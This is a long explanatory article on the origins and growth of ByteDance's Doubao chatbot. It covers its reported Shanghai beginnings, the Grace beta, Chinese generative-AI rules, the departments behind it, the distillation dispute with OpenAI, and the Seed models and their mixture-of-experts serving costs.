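# The origins of ByteDance's Doubao chatbot in Shanghai, its growth and its cost

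## What Doubao is and what was reported about its beginning

Doubao is an AI chatbot from ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok. It is named after the Chinese word for a steamed bun filled with bean paste. Users can type or speak to the app in everyday language, and it can answer questions, run searches and generate images and video, much like OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to Fortune. ByteDance launched it in August 2023. It is now the most widely used standalone AI app in China, with more than 200 million users a day according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026). Since May 2024 ByteDance has also used the name for the language models that produce the app's answers. These models can also run inside other companies' software.

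### The warehouse in Shanghai

*ByteDance's plan to dominate AI*, a July 2026 Financial Times feature by Wu and Olcott, reports that by the summer of 2023 dozens of ByteDance employees had begun work on a secret project in a converted brick warehouse in central Shanghai. The project had no name yet, and the engineers knew only that they belonged to the "AI innovation" unit. Their first task was to build a chatbot for the general public, similar to ChatGPT.

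Wu and Olcott describe the intended product as ByteDance's next "super-app". In China that word usually brings to mind Tencent's WeChat, which people use every day for messages, payments, taxis and much else. So in this account, ByteDance wanted an app that a very large number of people would open out of habit, a goal that went well beyond matching ChatGPT's answers.

The Brazilian magazine Exame told the story in the same month, but unless it had its own informants inside the project, the Financial Times is the only source for the warehouse. The opening scene names nobody who was there. The details (the brick building, the missing name, how little the engineers knew) are the kind only insiders could supply, which makes the story somewhat more credible. But those insiders would have been looking back over three years at a product that had won its market, and people can easily retell a hurried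 corporate reaction as a secret mission. "Secret" may also mean only "unannounced", which is true of most products before their launch.

If the team started from nothing at the beginning of June, it had less than three months before the public launch in August, with a test version called Grace in between. That is enough time to build a chat app around an existing language model, but very little time to build the model as well. *ByteDance's AI Legacy and Strategy*, an analyst's newsletter, dates the company's first large language model, Skylark, to the middle of 2023, so the people in the warehouse were most likely making the product while colleagues elsewhere made the model. That would also explain how a few dozen people could be enough, in a company that employed well over 100,000.

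Shanghai is a plausible place for Doubao to have begun, even though ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing. According to The Star's *All-in on AI* (2026), Alex Zhu was leading the Doubao team by early 2026. He had earlier co-founded Musical.ly, a Shanghai lip-syncing app that ByteDance bought and merged into TikTok, so the company had people in the city who knew how to make a consumer app popular. This link is only circumstantial and doesn't show whether any of them worked in the warehouse.

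### ByteDance in 2023

Zhang Yiming founded ByteDance in 2012, and by 2023 Liang Rubo was chief executive. One of the company's early successes was Toutiao, an app that gathers news from many publishers and picks a different selection for each reader. ByteDance launched Douyin, a short-video app for China, in 2016 and TikTok, its international counterpart, in 2017.

These apps all rely on a recommendation algorithm, which uses what a person has watched, skipped, liked or shared to estimate how likely they are to stay with each available item, then puts the most promising items at the top. Every swipe gives the algorithm more data. People stay longer, and ByteDance sells ads between the videos.

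ByteDance's revenue rose by more than 30% in 2022 and passed $80 billion, according to The Information's *Revenue at TikTok Owner ByteDance Rose More Than 30% in 2022*. Advertising was the largest part of that total, which also included online shopping and the virtual gifts that viewers buy for live performers. ByteDance is a private company and does not have to publish full accounts as a listed one would, so figures about it mostly come from reporters with inside sources, from outside data firms, or from ByteDance when it chooses to give them.

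When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, ByteDance had money, engineers and a decade of experience with AI, but that experience was in recommendation algorithms. These choose among videos that people have already made, whereas a chatbot has to compose new answers. Some of the skills carry over, such as running large numbers of chips or testing small changes on millions of users, but a company that is good at recommending videos isn't necessarily good at building chatbots. ByteDance reportedly had an AI lab from the mid-2010s, according to *ByteDance’s AI Legacy and Strategy*, but it didn't release its first large language model, Skylark, until the middle of 2023.

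ChatGPT also mattered to ByteDance commercially, because an advertising company depends on people's attention. If people began using a chatbot to ask questions and pass the time, they would do less of both on Douyin, and the chatbot's owner would gain their habitual use. ByteDance's existing apps also had less room left to grow. The Star reported in 2026 that TikTok's user base was already so large that strong growth was becoming difficult. A report from three years later can't prove what managers were thinking in 2023, though Douyin, which was older and confined to one country, presumably faced the same limit sooner. *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race* (Zhang, 2024) reported that by May 2024 the company had made catching up in AI a priority.

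ByteDance first had to catch up with other Chinese companies. Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023. Alibaba, the online-shopping and cloud company, followed in April with Tongyi Qianwen, and iFlytek, a specialist in speech recognition, in May with Spark. ByteDance came later, but the gap was smaller than it looks from these dates, because Baidu at first admitted people from a waiting list and opened Ernie Bot to everyone only at the end of August 2023, when Doubao was already out.

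OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and Chinese rules require companies to register AI apps with the government before people can download them. Flanders-China's *ByteDance's Doubao is China's top ChatGPT-like app* gives this as the reason domestic products dominate the market. The rule protected ByteDance, Baidu and Alibaba alike from the strongest foreign chatbots, so it can't explain why Doubao in particular came out ahead.

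ByteDance was also not an obvious choice to lead Chinese AI. A Fortune article from the years of TikTok's rise explained why Beijing might not have chosen it. The government wanted AI for economic power, social governance and military strength, while ByteDance made entertaining videos and had to apologise for some of them. A company known for entertainment was fairly well placed to make a chatbot for ordinary people, but this was not yet clear in 2023.

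### What a chatbot does, and what it costs to run

A large language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, high for "Paris" and very low for "cheese". The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A chatbot is a language model trained further to respond helpfully, with an app that passes on the user's message and shows the reply. Because this process doesn't look up facts, a chatbot can write fluently and still be wrong, so many chatbots now search the web before they answer.

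A model learns during training. The program predicts the next token in a passage, compares the prediction with the actual token, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. It does this over trillions of tokens. Inference is running the trained model each time someone asks it a question. The parameters stay fixed, but the computer still has to run the calculation for each token of the reply.

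Training gets most of the attention because it is a single enormous expense. For a popular app it may well be the smaller one, as some rough arithmetic shows. Engineers commonly reckon with about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token in training, and about two per parameter for each token in inference. Take an imaginary model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens:

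- Training takes 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion operations, or 6 × 10²⁴.
- A reply that involves 1,000 tokens, counting both the question and the answer, takes 2 × 100 billion × 1,000 operations, or 2 × 10¹⁴.
- Thirty billion replies therefore use as much computing as the whole training run.

Thirty billion sounds like a lot. But if 100 million people each ask for ten replies a day, the app gets there in a month. (These are round numbers chosen to show the proportions, not Doubao's own. Real models also use various tricks to save computing, and companies train many experimental versions that never reach the public, which pushes the balance back towards training.)

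The biggest difference between a chatbot and ByteDance's existing video business is the cost of serving users. Once someone has made a video, showing it to another viewer costs very little, and the advertising around it brings in money. A chatbot has to compute each reply afresh, so a free one costs more to run as it gains users and they ask more questions.

### Counting the users

Companies and data firms usually measure an app's audience in active users. The monthly figure is the number of people, or devices, counted as opening the app at least once in a month, and the daily figure is the same for a single day. If 30 million people each open an app on one day of a 30-day month, spread evenly, it has 30 million monthly users but only a million daily users. If the same people open it every day, both figures are 30 million. The daily figure is therefore better evidence of habit, and comparing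 one app's monthly figure with another's daily figure is misleading.

Neither figure measures how much people use the app. Someone who opens it by accident counts as much as someone who spends two hours on homework with it, although the second person costs ByteDance far more. It is also somewhat unclear who is doing the counting. ByteDance can see its own traffic, while an outside firm has to estimate it, often from a sample of phones. A person with a phone and a tablet may be counted twice.

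Doubao is a "standalone" AI app, meaning that people install and open it to use the AI. Other assistants are built into apps that people already have for another purpose, as Meta's is in the messaging service WhatsApp. These assistants can reach the host app's whole audience from the start, and many of their users may have tried them only because a button was there. Rankings of AI apps often leave them out, which is reasonable because the two kinds of use are hard to compare. First place among standalone apps is therefore a narrower achievement than being the AI that most people in China use.

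### The parts of ByteDance behind the app

Doubao relies on several ByteDance departments. Flow runs the app, along with the company's other AI apps. Seed researches and trains the models. *ByteDance's AI Legacy and Strategy* compares Seed to Damo Academy, Alibaba's research arm. Volcano Engine, the cloud business, sells access to the models to other companies, so a person can use a Doubao model through a shop or a bank without installing the Doubao app.

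Two other products, Douyin and Feishu, existed before the chatbot. Douyin is the Chinese short-video app, which has a large audience. Feishu is a workplace app for chat, documents and calendars, which ByteDance sells abroad as Lark. Caixin Global (2026) describes it as a competitor to platforms from Alibaba and Tencent. Stanciuc (2026), in *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao*, reported in July that ByteDance was dividing Lark between the Doubao team and the cloud business.

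This list does not include the "AI innovation" unit from the Shanghai story. Flow seems the most likely successor to that unit, since it runs the app that the warehouse team set out to build. But the press first mentioned Flow by name in November 2023, about three months after Doubao's launch.

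## How the secret project became a public app

Reporters in China were writing about ByteDance's plans for language models by February 2023, months before the summer in which Wu and Olcott set the Shanghai story. These early articles are short and rely mostly on unnamed employees, but they were written before anyone knew whether the product would succeed. None of them mentions a warehouse. They report that ByteDance staff were testing a chatbot by the start of June, so the work is unlikely to have begun that summer.

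### Work on language models before the chatbot

ByteDance set up its first team for large AI models in January 2023, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Gathers Multiple Executives to Increase AI R&D*, an early 2024 article that draws on the Chinese outlet Tech Planet. The news came out on 23 February, when the technology site 36Kr reported that about ten people were working on language under ByteDance's search department and another group on images. The company's AI Lab and applied machine learning team had also lent staff, and ByteDance expected to have a language model by the middle of the year, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Joins China's Large Language Model R&D Boom Driven by ChatGPT*.

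At that point ByteDance wanted the model for its existing search and advertising businesses, as TechNode (2023) also reported, citing 36Kr. Either ByteDance decided later to build a separate chatbot for the public, or 36Kr's sources didn't know about that plan.

Zhu Wenjia oversaw both groups. He had been chief architect of search at Baidu before he joined ByteDance in 2015 to work on Toutiao, its news app. He became Toutiao's chief executive in 2019 and TikTok's technical head in 2021, and ByteDance called him back from Singapore to run the new teams. In March the company also hired Yang Hongxia, who had led Alibaba's work on a very large model called M6. Dong (2023) reported that she would lead the language generation team. ByteDance was hiring people who had built large models elsewhere, but its language team was still tiny.

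Liang Rubo, the chief executive, later said the company had reacted too slowly. According to an article on NetEase, he told staff in January 2024 that GPT had not come up in the half-yearly technical reviews until 2023, although OpenAI released the first GPT model in 2018. Fortune (2024) quoted his complaint that employees were "not sensitive enough to external changes". In the version on the Chinese trade site 扬帆出海, discussions of GPT began only in mid-2023. That date can't be right for the whole company if a team had been working on a language model since the winter.

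### Grace

The chatbot first appeared in the press under the code name Grace. In early June 2023, Tech Planet learned that ByteDance was testing it internally. Later that month, a company spokesperson confirmed the project to Bloomberg without giving details. Li (2023), in *ByteDance Said to Launch ChatGPT-Like Grace Public Beta, Jumping into AIGC Market*, recounts both reports. An anonymous tester told Bloomberg about a pop-up message for employees, which stated that Grace ran on several large language models.

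The use of several models suggests that ByteDance built the chat app so that engineers could change the model underneath it. They could then work on the app before the company's own model was ready, and compare the answers of different models. Bloomberg's tester apparently didn't name the models. ByteDance's Volcano Engine had already opened a service in late June that offered business customers models from seven other companies and research institutes, including Baichuan and MiniMax, but that doesn't mean Grace used any of them.

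In July, ByteDance moved Lu You, who ran the social side of Douyin, to the language model team under Zhu Wenjia, TechNode (2023) reported, citing Tech Planet. It also cited a source who said a chatbot and a text-to-image assistant were in development. ByteDance had not confirmed the report. The move gave the team someone who knew how to run a consumer product, and Lu later took charge of the Doubao mobile app.

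On 7 August Tech Planet reported that some people outside the company could try Grace too. They needed an invitation or an authorised account, and logged in at gracebot.cn with an email address or a Lark account. Much as in ChatGPT, users typed a question, rated the answer with a thumbs up or down, and could ask for another attempt. The ratings were meant to help improve the bot's responses. Grace could also generate images from a written request, such as pictures of the cartoon cat Doraemon, and edit existing ones.

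The person in charge of the project told Tech Planet that Grace was not yet a mature product and was still far behind the leading foreign models. This may have been partly modesty, to keep expectations low before the release. But Tech Planet came to a similar view from users' screenshots, which showed that Grace met basic needs and had room to improve in both conversation and drawing. A former member of the project later told the same outlet that everyone was working overtime to finish it because managers thought it might become the company's first AI product.

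### The rules on public chatbots

While ByteDance was testing Grace, the Chinese government was finishing its rules for chatbots. Regulators published a draft in April 2023 and the final version on 10 July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. Seven government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the final text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), or interim measures on generative AI services.

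Under Article 2, the rules apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there are exempt. ByteDance could therefore test Grace on its own employees without falling under the rules, but a public release in mainland China would be covered.

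Article 17 requires a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to go through a security assessment, and its provider to file the algorithm with the regulator. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, the lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) call these two steps the core regulatory requirements for such products. The press usually describes the result as "approval", and in practice it worked that way. The filing procedure comes from China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, so ByteDance presumably knew it well from its news and video apps.

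App stores had already begun to act. 解 and 赵 describe how the operator of a leading app store announced on 31 July that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. It told the developers that they lacked the licences required to operate in China. A company that ignored the rules could lose its main way of reaching phone users, which matters a great deal for a product meant for the general public.

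Other companies also seem to have timed their releases around the rules. Fortune (2023) reported in July that Alibaba and Baidu had not yet opened their tools to the public, and that experts believed the big companies were waiting for the final version.

### Two launch dates in August

On 17 August, two days after the rules took effect, ByteDance's Chinese business, Douyin Group, announced that it had begun external testing of a chatbot called Doubao, previously named Grace. KrASIA's *Baidu's Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* gives this date and says that Doubao ran on the company's own model, Yunque, known in English as Skylark. Pandaily's *ByteDance Launches Its First Large-scale AI Conversation Product "Dou Bao"* says that Doubao had a website and an Android app, and that people could register without an invitation code. The app could read its answers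 aloud, and besides the main assistant it offered an English teacher called Elaine and a writing helper.

The first approvals came two weeks later. Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023) reported them on 30 August, citing people familiar with the matter, and Pandaily's *China Approves the First Batch of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* dates the announcement to 31 August. ByteDance was one of eight companies and institutions approved. It launched Doubao to the public on 31 August, according to a Financial Times report cited in PYMNTS's *ByteDance and Baidu Release AI Chatbots to Public After Regulatory Approval*.

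Doubao's launch can be dated to either 17 or 31 August 2023. On 17 August, ByteDance opened what it called a test to people who downloaded the app or visited the site. On 31 August, it had permission for a full public service.

It is less clear what the law allowed in the two weeks between. An app that anyone can install without an invitation looks very much like a service for the public, and Article 2 has no obvious exemption for apps labelled as tests. ByteDance may have already submitted its paperwork or had an informal understanding with the regulator. The delay in approval did the company no visible harm. Baidu, which was more cautious or had less choice, kept Ernie Bot closed to the general public until the approvals came.

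The dates also suggest that ByteDance released the app when it did because waiting for a better model would have left the first weeks of an open market to Baidu and the others. The rules had just come into force, and approvals were on the way. ByteDance's own staff had called the app immature ten days earlier, and Grace can't have improved very much in that time.

### Could the project have begun that summer?

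Employees were testing Grace at the beginning of June, so at least a prototype existed before the summer had properly begun. A summer start, taken literally, would have left about ten weeks at most before the outside test on 7 August. ByteDance was also doing other chatbot work. Li mentions reports from May that TikTok was testing a chatbot called Tako, which answered questions inside the video app.

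A start in spring fits the evidence better. TAIBO's *ByteFlow team adjustment* (2025) dates ByteDance's decision to explore AI products to March 2023. It is a weak source, a clumsily translated repost written two and a half years later. Still, a decision in March would have given the team two or three months to prepare a first version for colleagues to try, which is quick but quite possible.

Another problem with the story is that Wu and Olcott write that the project had no name at the time, yet Tech Planet already knew the name Grace in early June. Wu and Olcott's sources may have misremembered spring as summer. Or the warehouse team may have joined a project that was already running and heard little about what others had done. Getting the date wrong by a couple of months would be an ordinary mistake after three years, and wouldn't mean that the scene itself was invented.

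The project can't have stayed secret for long. By the end of June, ByteDance had invited its employees to try the chatbot, and a spokesperson had confirmed that it existed. If engineers in Shanghai really knew only the name of their unit, that was probably before June.

### The overseas twin, Cici

ByteDance also released a version of the chatbot for other countries, called Cici and since renamed Dola. Wikipedia's *Doubao* dates its launch to August 2023, the same month as Doubao's. South China Morning Post's *Douyin CEO Kelly Zhang steps down as head of TikTok's Chinese version*, a more reliable source, is less exact and places both launches in the second half of that year. Cici was certainly out by late November, when 36Kr mentioned it.

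ByteDance kept Doubao and Cici separate, as it did with Douyin and TikTok, but this time it also had a legal reason. The Chinese rules exempt technology for use in other countries, Fortune reported in July 2023, so Cici did not have to wait for approval in Beijing. Cici could also run on different models. Pandaily reported in early 2024 that ByteDance's overseas AI products used models that other companies had made abroad, while Doubao ran on ByteDance's own.

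Cici briefly ranked first in the Google Play store in Argentina and Peru, and stayed around the top ten in the Philippines and Indonesia. Such rankings mostly reflect a burst of downloads and are poor evidence that people kept using the app.

### Flow and the people who ran it

The department behind both apps became public on 27 November 2023, when 36Kr reported that ByteDance had set up a new department called Flow. ChainCatcher's *ByteDance has established a new AI department called Flow* (2023) summarises the report. In a recruitment post, Flow called itself an "AI innovation business team" that had already launched Doubao and Cici and was working on more products.

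The wording is very close to the name of the "AI innovation" unit in the Shanghai story, which strengthens the case that Flow grew out of that unit, but nobody has shown that the two are the same. "AI innovation" is a generic name, and TMTPost's *ByteDance Suggests Chinese Sora Rival Boximator is Too Premature to Use* uses the same words simply to describe Flow's business. ByteDance also transferred staff to Flow from Lark and Douyin, according to Liao and Zhu (2023), in *China's ByteDance Sets Up New Division Focusing on AI Applications*. A document linking the two units, or a named employee who moved from one to the other, would show whether they are the same, but so far neither has appeared.

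In November 36Kr named two leaders. Zhu Wenjia ran the business side while still heading the language model team, and Hong Dingkun, a ByteDance vice president, was responsible for the technology. Pandaily's account from early 2024 adds a third, Zhu Jun, who was in charge of the products. Zhu Jun is the Chinese name of Alex Zhu, the co-founder of Musical.ly. (He and Zhu Wenjia share a common surname, which makes headlines about "Zhu" easy to misread.)

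It isn't certain when Alex Zhu took over the products. TAIBO reports that he was in charge from March 2023, well before the department had its name, but 36Kr's November report doesn't mention him. He may have been directing the work informally, or TAIBO's source may have wrongly assumed that he already held his later job.

By early 2024 about 50 people were working on Doubao and Cici. Pandaily's English text lists about ten more people on Cici, but the Chinese version on 扬帆出海 includes them in the 50, which would leave somewhat fewer than 40 for Doubao. Pandaily probably mistranslated the sentence. Either way, the number is close to the "dozens" in the Shanghai story, which supports the idea that the people in the warehouse were building the app. The language model team fits less well, with about ten people in February 2023. Liao and Zhu still gave that figure in November, but they seem to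 have taken it from the earlier reports, so it isn't reliable evidence of the team's size by then.

Flow was short of people and had been advertising many jobs to other ByteDance employees since November. Qi Junyuan, a vice president at Feishu and the founder of Teambition, a tool for office teams, was among those who joined Flow. He ran Doubao's desktop version, and Lu You ran the mobile version.

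TAIBO, citing unnamed sources, reported that Zhao Qi took charge of the Doubao product on 24 September 2025, including both versions and the team that decided how the product should use its models. Zhao came from human resources for ByteDance's AI staff and had earlier led the company's growth centre. Zhao reported to Alex Zhu, who remained head of the product line.

### Why ByteDance separated the app from the model

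Sources disagree about when Seed, the model department alongside Flow, began. South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure* dates it to early 2023, while Cheng's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* dates the start of both departments to the end of that year. Most likely the South China Morning Post counts from the first model team, and Cheng from when the departments ranked alongside Douyin.

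According to the Chinese business outlet LatePost, as cited in Pandaily's *ByteDance's All-In Strategy on AI Development*, the company kept both departments separate from its older businesses so that they could report directly to the founders and wouldn't have to follow the usual rules on expansion, pay and evaluation. That freedom is useful for a chatbot, which costs money long before it earns any. Inside Douyin, the same team would have had to compete for engineers with teams building features that brought in advertising revenue immediately.

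LatePost's explanation doesn't cover the split between Flow and Seed, so the reasons for it have to be inferred. Training a new model can take months, while an app team may want to change a screen several times in a week. Volcano Engine's customers also use the models, and a research team that answered to the app might neglect them. Grace had already shown that an app could run on more than one model.

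The drawback is that the people who hear users' complaints can't directly order a change to the model. At first ByteDance avoided much of this problem by having Zhu Wenjia lead both sides, so they were less separate than their two names suggest. The separation became clearer when the company hired Wu Yonghui from Google to lead basic research. Wu reported to Liang Rubo, and several Seed team leaders who had reported to Zhu now reported to Wu.

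### Why Shanghai

ByteDance's Douyin Group has had a base in Shanghai's Yangpu district since 2020, according to China Daily's *Yangpu launches 'Urban AI Factory' in partnership with ByteDance* (2025). The base could have housed a team, but the article doesn't connect it with Doubao. Large companies have offices in many cities, so the base alone doesn't show that Doubao began in Shanghai.

Alex Zhu's background at Musical.ly is a better explanation, but only if he was already in charge when ByteDance chose the first product team. That depends on TAIBO's date of March 2023, which is the least well-supported date in the chronology.

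Tech Planet, in the account that Pandaily translated, says ByteDance moved some of its best people into a new AI applications group in Shanghai at the end of 2023. The passage is about a project to combine AI with Douyin and with the company's commercial products, and Doubao had already been out for months. So this can't be the team that built Grace, although someone looking back in 2026 could easily confuse the two teams.

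Pandaily counted five of the eight organisations approved in August 2023 as Beijing institutions, and ByteDance was very likely one of them. That would fit the model being developed in Beijing and the app in Shanghai, but it is weak evidence, because a filing depends on where a company is registered, and its engineers may well work elsewhere.

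## The models behind the app

The Doubao app ran on a model called Skylark in August 2023, and ByteDance has replaced the model several times since. Users notice the changes only in what the app can do, such as reading a longer document or working through a problem before it answers.

### Skylark and the first Doubao models

ByteDance's first goals for its models were modest. In December 2023, Alex Heath of The Verge reported in *ByteDance is secretly using OpenAI’s tech to build a competitor* that the team had orders to match GPT-3.5 by the end of that year and GPT-4 by the middle of 2024. The first target, GPT-3.5, was the model OpenAI had launched ChatGPT with a year earlier. According to Heath, ByteDance's model was already larger than GPT-3.5, with about 200 billion parameters compared with 175 billion.

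In May 2024 ByteDance released a family of models called Doubao and cut its prices for business customers. One of them, Doubao-Pro-4k, scored 75.96 in the objective part of FlagEval, an outside evaluation, according to *ByteDance’s AI Legacy and Strategy*. Among models with private parameters, only GPT-4 scored higher. On that test at least, ByteDance had nearly met its mid-2024 target. An upgrade in August 2024 improved the models' images and gave their synthetic voices more emotion.

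By December 2024 the Seed team believed it had caught up with GPT-4o, the model OpenAI had released that May. Zhang Chi, who worked at Seed from 2025 to 2026 and now teaches at Peking University, says this in Into Asia's interview *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, adding that the team was judging by its own standard. He joined only afterwards, so he must have heard this from colleagues. Then DeepSeek, a much smaller Chinese company, released a model that could reason through problems, and Seed's staff realised that theirs was not good enough.

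### Project Seed and OpenAI's models

In 2023 the team was using OpenAI's models while trying to match them. Heath, who had seen internal documents and employees' conversations on Lark, reported that the model project, code-named Project Seed, relied on OpenAI's API during nearly every phase of development, including training and evaluation. An API lets a company's own programs send questions to a model and receive the answers. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use those answers to develop competing models. Microsoft, which sold ByteDance its access, had the same rule.

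The employees apparently knew this, and they discussed how to "whitewash" the evidence. They used the API so heavily that they regularly reached their maximum allowance. A few months before the article, around the time the Chinese government approved Doubao, according to Heath, ByteDance ordered the team to stop using GPT-generated text at any stage of development. His sources said that staff still used the API to evaluate the model behind Doubao.

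Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. A developer has a strong model answer many questions, then trains its own model to predict those answers token by token. This is much quicker than paying experts to write the answers, and the new model gains some of the stronger model's ability. Using GPT-4 to grade a new model's answers is a milder form of dependence, because none of GPT-4's text has to enter the training data. Heath counts both as violations of the terms.

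ByteDance spokesperson Jodi Seth acknowledged to Heath that the team had used GPT-generated data for annotation early in the project, and said it had removed the data from the training set around the middle of 2023. She also said that Microsoft had licensed ByteDance to use GPT, that ByteDance used it in products outside China, and that Doubao ran on a model ByteDance had developed itself. ByteDance told AI Business that it used OpenAI's API "to a very limited extent" (*TikTok Parent Allegedly Used OpenAI’s API to Build Rival Models*). The company also said it had put safeguards in place as early as April (Caixin Global, 2023).

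OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account while it investigated. It left open whether it would close the account or only ask for changes, though The Decoder's *OpenAI bans TikTok company Bytedance from ChatGPT due to possible data theft* made the suspension sound final. OpenAI's spokesperson called ByteDance's use of the API "minimal", but this may understate the total, because ByteDance was buying access through Microsoft and OpenAI may have counted only the traffic on ByteDance's account with OpenAI.

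It is unclear from the dates whether ByteDance retrained the model after removing the GPT data. Deleting text from a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. If ByteDance removed the data in the middle of 2023 and opened Doubao to outside users on 17 August, it had perhaps two months to repeat any affected training. That is feasible for the late stages, which usually use annotated examples, but much harder for a full training run. Seth's statement that the model was "self-developed" could be true whether or not ByteDance retrained it.

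Three years later ByteDance publicly opposed distillation. On 5 December, 王 (2026) reported in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* that Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for the later stages of model training, had explained the policy at a student awards ceremony. Zhu said distillation was the easiest way to release a fairly strong model within months, but ByteDance had decided against it after internal discussion. Heath had named Zhu as the leader of Project Seed in 2023.

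Zhu gave two reasons. The first was that models will increasingly think in a form that people can't read, so there will be less worth copying. The second, to which he gave more weight, was the effect on research. If a team adds a few trillion tokens of good distilled text late in training, the model improves quickly, but the team can no longer tell whether its own earlier work was any good and learns very little about how to build the next model.

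The second reason is convincing because it concerns ByteDance's own interests and doesn't depend on respect for anyone's terms of service. But the company also has a motive to advertise the policy. US laboratories have accused Chinese firms of distilling their models, and Moonshot, a Beijing AI company, has been accused of relying on Anthropic's work for its Kimi K3, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model to chase the frontier*. China disputes the claims.

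Outsiders can't inspect the training data. The nearest thing to evidence is *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a technical report on how ByteDance's researchers built a reasoning model. Human experts prompted an internal model to produce the first examples of worked reasoning, which fits the policy. But the researchers also used unnamed leading reasoning models to find mistakes in the reference answers to their training problems. If those models came from other companies, they influenced the training data without supplying its text.

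### Seed1.5-Thinking and the mixture of experts

Seed1.5-Thinking is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before answering. ByteDance's researchers first trained it on 400,000 examples, most of them problems with a known solution. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times, a second program marks the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

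Marking is hard because a correct answer can take several forms. The researchers' first marking program, for example, only sometimes accepted 2¹⁹ in place of 524,288, though they are the same number. They built a second program that reasons through an answer before marking it. On 456 cases that the first program could not handle reliably, it was right 82.7% of the time, and the second was right 99.3% of the time.

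The finished model scored 86.7% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. This was level with OpenAI's o3-mini-high and well ahead of DeepSeek's R1. On a harder set of problems that ByteDance commissioned, it trailed OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who compared it with R1 on everyday requests, such as creative writing and general questions, gave ByteDance's model 8% more positive feedback, which probably matters more for a consumer app than the mathematics scores.

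Seed1.5-Thinking generates many tokens as it reasons. Its mixture-of-experts design keeps the cost down by using only 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters for each token.

Language models consist of many layers, and each token passes through all of them. A layer has two main parts. The attention module lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and the feed-forward network then processes the token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model each layer has several feed-forward networks, the "experts", in place of one. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MegaScale-Infer*, a paper from Seed and Peking University, describe what happens to each token:

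1. A small gating network multiplies the list of numbers that represents the token by parameters it has learned, which gives a score for every expert.
2. The layer selects the few experts with the highest scores.
3. Those experts process the token, and the rest do no work on it.
4. The layer adds the results together, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

For a token x, the output is y = Σ gᵢ(x)·Eᵢ(x), where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ(x) is its weight, and the sum covers only the selected experts. The name "expert" is a little misleading because the division of labour emerges during training, and nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or cooking.

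In Mixtral 8x22B, for example, a model from the French company Mistral, each layer has eight experts and selects two for each token. The model has about 141 billion parameters, of which about 39 billion are active for each token. The six idle experts account for the other 102 billion, or about 17 billion each across all the layers. The two selected experts account for about 34 billion of the active parameters, and every token uses the remaining 5 billion.

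Seed1.5-Thinking needs about 40 billion operations per token, using the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for each token would need 400 billion. Seed1.5-Thinking could therefore write ten times as many tokens with the same amount of computing, and use many of them for intermediate steps.

In practice some of the saving disappears. A chip has to read an expert's parameters from memory before it can use them, and this takes as long for one token as for a hundred. Operators therefore process many users' tokens together. Zhu and colleagues calculate how many tokens are needed to keep Nvidia's A100 chip fully busy. The chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second but read only 2 trillion bytes, so it can perform 156 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Each parameter takes up two bytes and needs two operations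 per token, so at least 156 tokens must share the same parameters.

If 156 tokens arrive at a layer that sends each one to two of its eight experts, each expert receives 39 on average, and its chip works at a quarter of its capacity. Adding experts makes the problem worse, and waiting for more tokens would delay responses to users.

Zhu and colleagues' solution is to put the attention modules and the experts on separate chips. Several copies of the attention modules send their tokens to the same set of experts, so each expert gets a fuller load. The system also splits the tokens into small groups that go back and forth between the two sets of chips, so that neither set is idle for long. In tests on models of 132 to 317 billion parameters, each chip produced up to 1.9 times as many tokens as with the best existing systems. The paper doesn't give a figure for Doubao itself, but Seed1.5-Thinking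 is within that size range, and ByteDance has good reason to use such a method because it answers so many questions for free.

### From Doubao 1.6 to Seed 2.1

Doubao 1.6 followed in June 2025. It could process 256,000 tokens at once, about as much text as a long book, and turn extended thinking on or off depending on the question. It could also operate software through on-screen buttons and menus, so a user could book a hotel room in what looked like one step. *ByteDance's AI Legacy and Strategy* describes a new research function that searched the web and assembled a report in 5 to 30 minutes.

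ByteDance was improving faster in video. In early 2024, after OpenAI had shown its video generator Sora, ByteDance said its own experimental tool still had "a big gap" with the leading models, according to South China Morning Post's *AI takes priority at TikTok owner ByteDance*. By June 2025 its Seedance model had overtaken Google's Veo in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking. ByteDance had an advantage because it could train Seedance on its own enormous stock of videos. The latest version, Seedance 2.5, makes 30-second clips in one go. ByteDance announced it on 31 July 2026 and said it would add the model to Doubao's professional version, as 每日经济新闻's *字节跳动推出Seedance 2.5模型* (2026) reported.

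ByteDance released its next major generation of language models, called both Doubao 2.0 and Seed 2.0, on 14 February 2026, just before the Lunar New Year holiday. According to Baptista (2026), in *China’s ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for 'agent era'*, the company presented it as a model for the "agent era", in which AI carries out multi-step tasks as well as answering questions. ByteDance claimed that the Pro version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in complex reasoning and multi-step tasks, at roughly a tenth of the cost.

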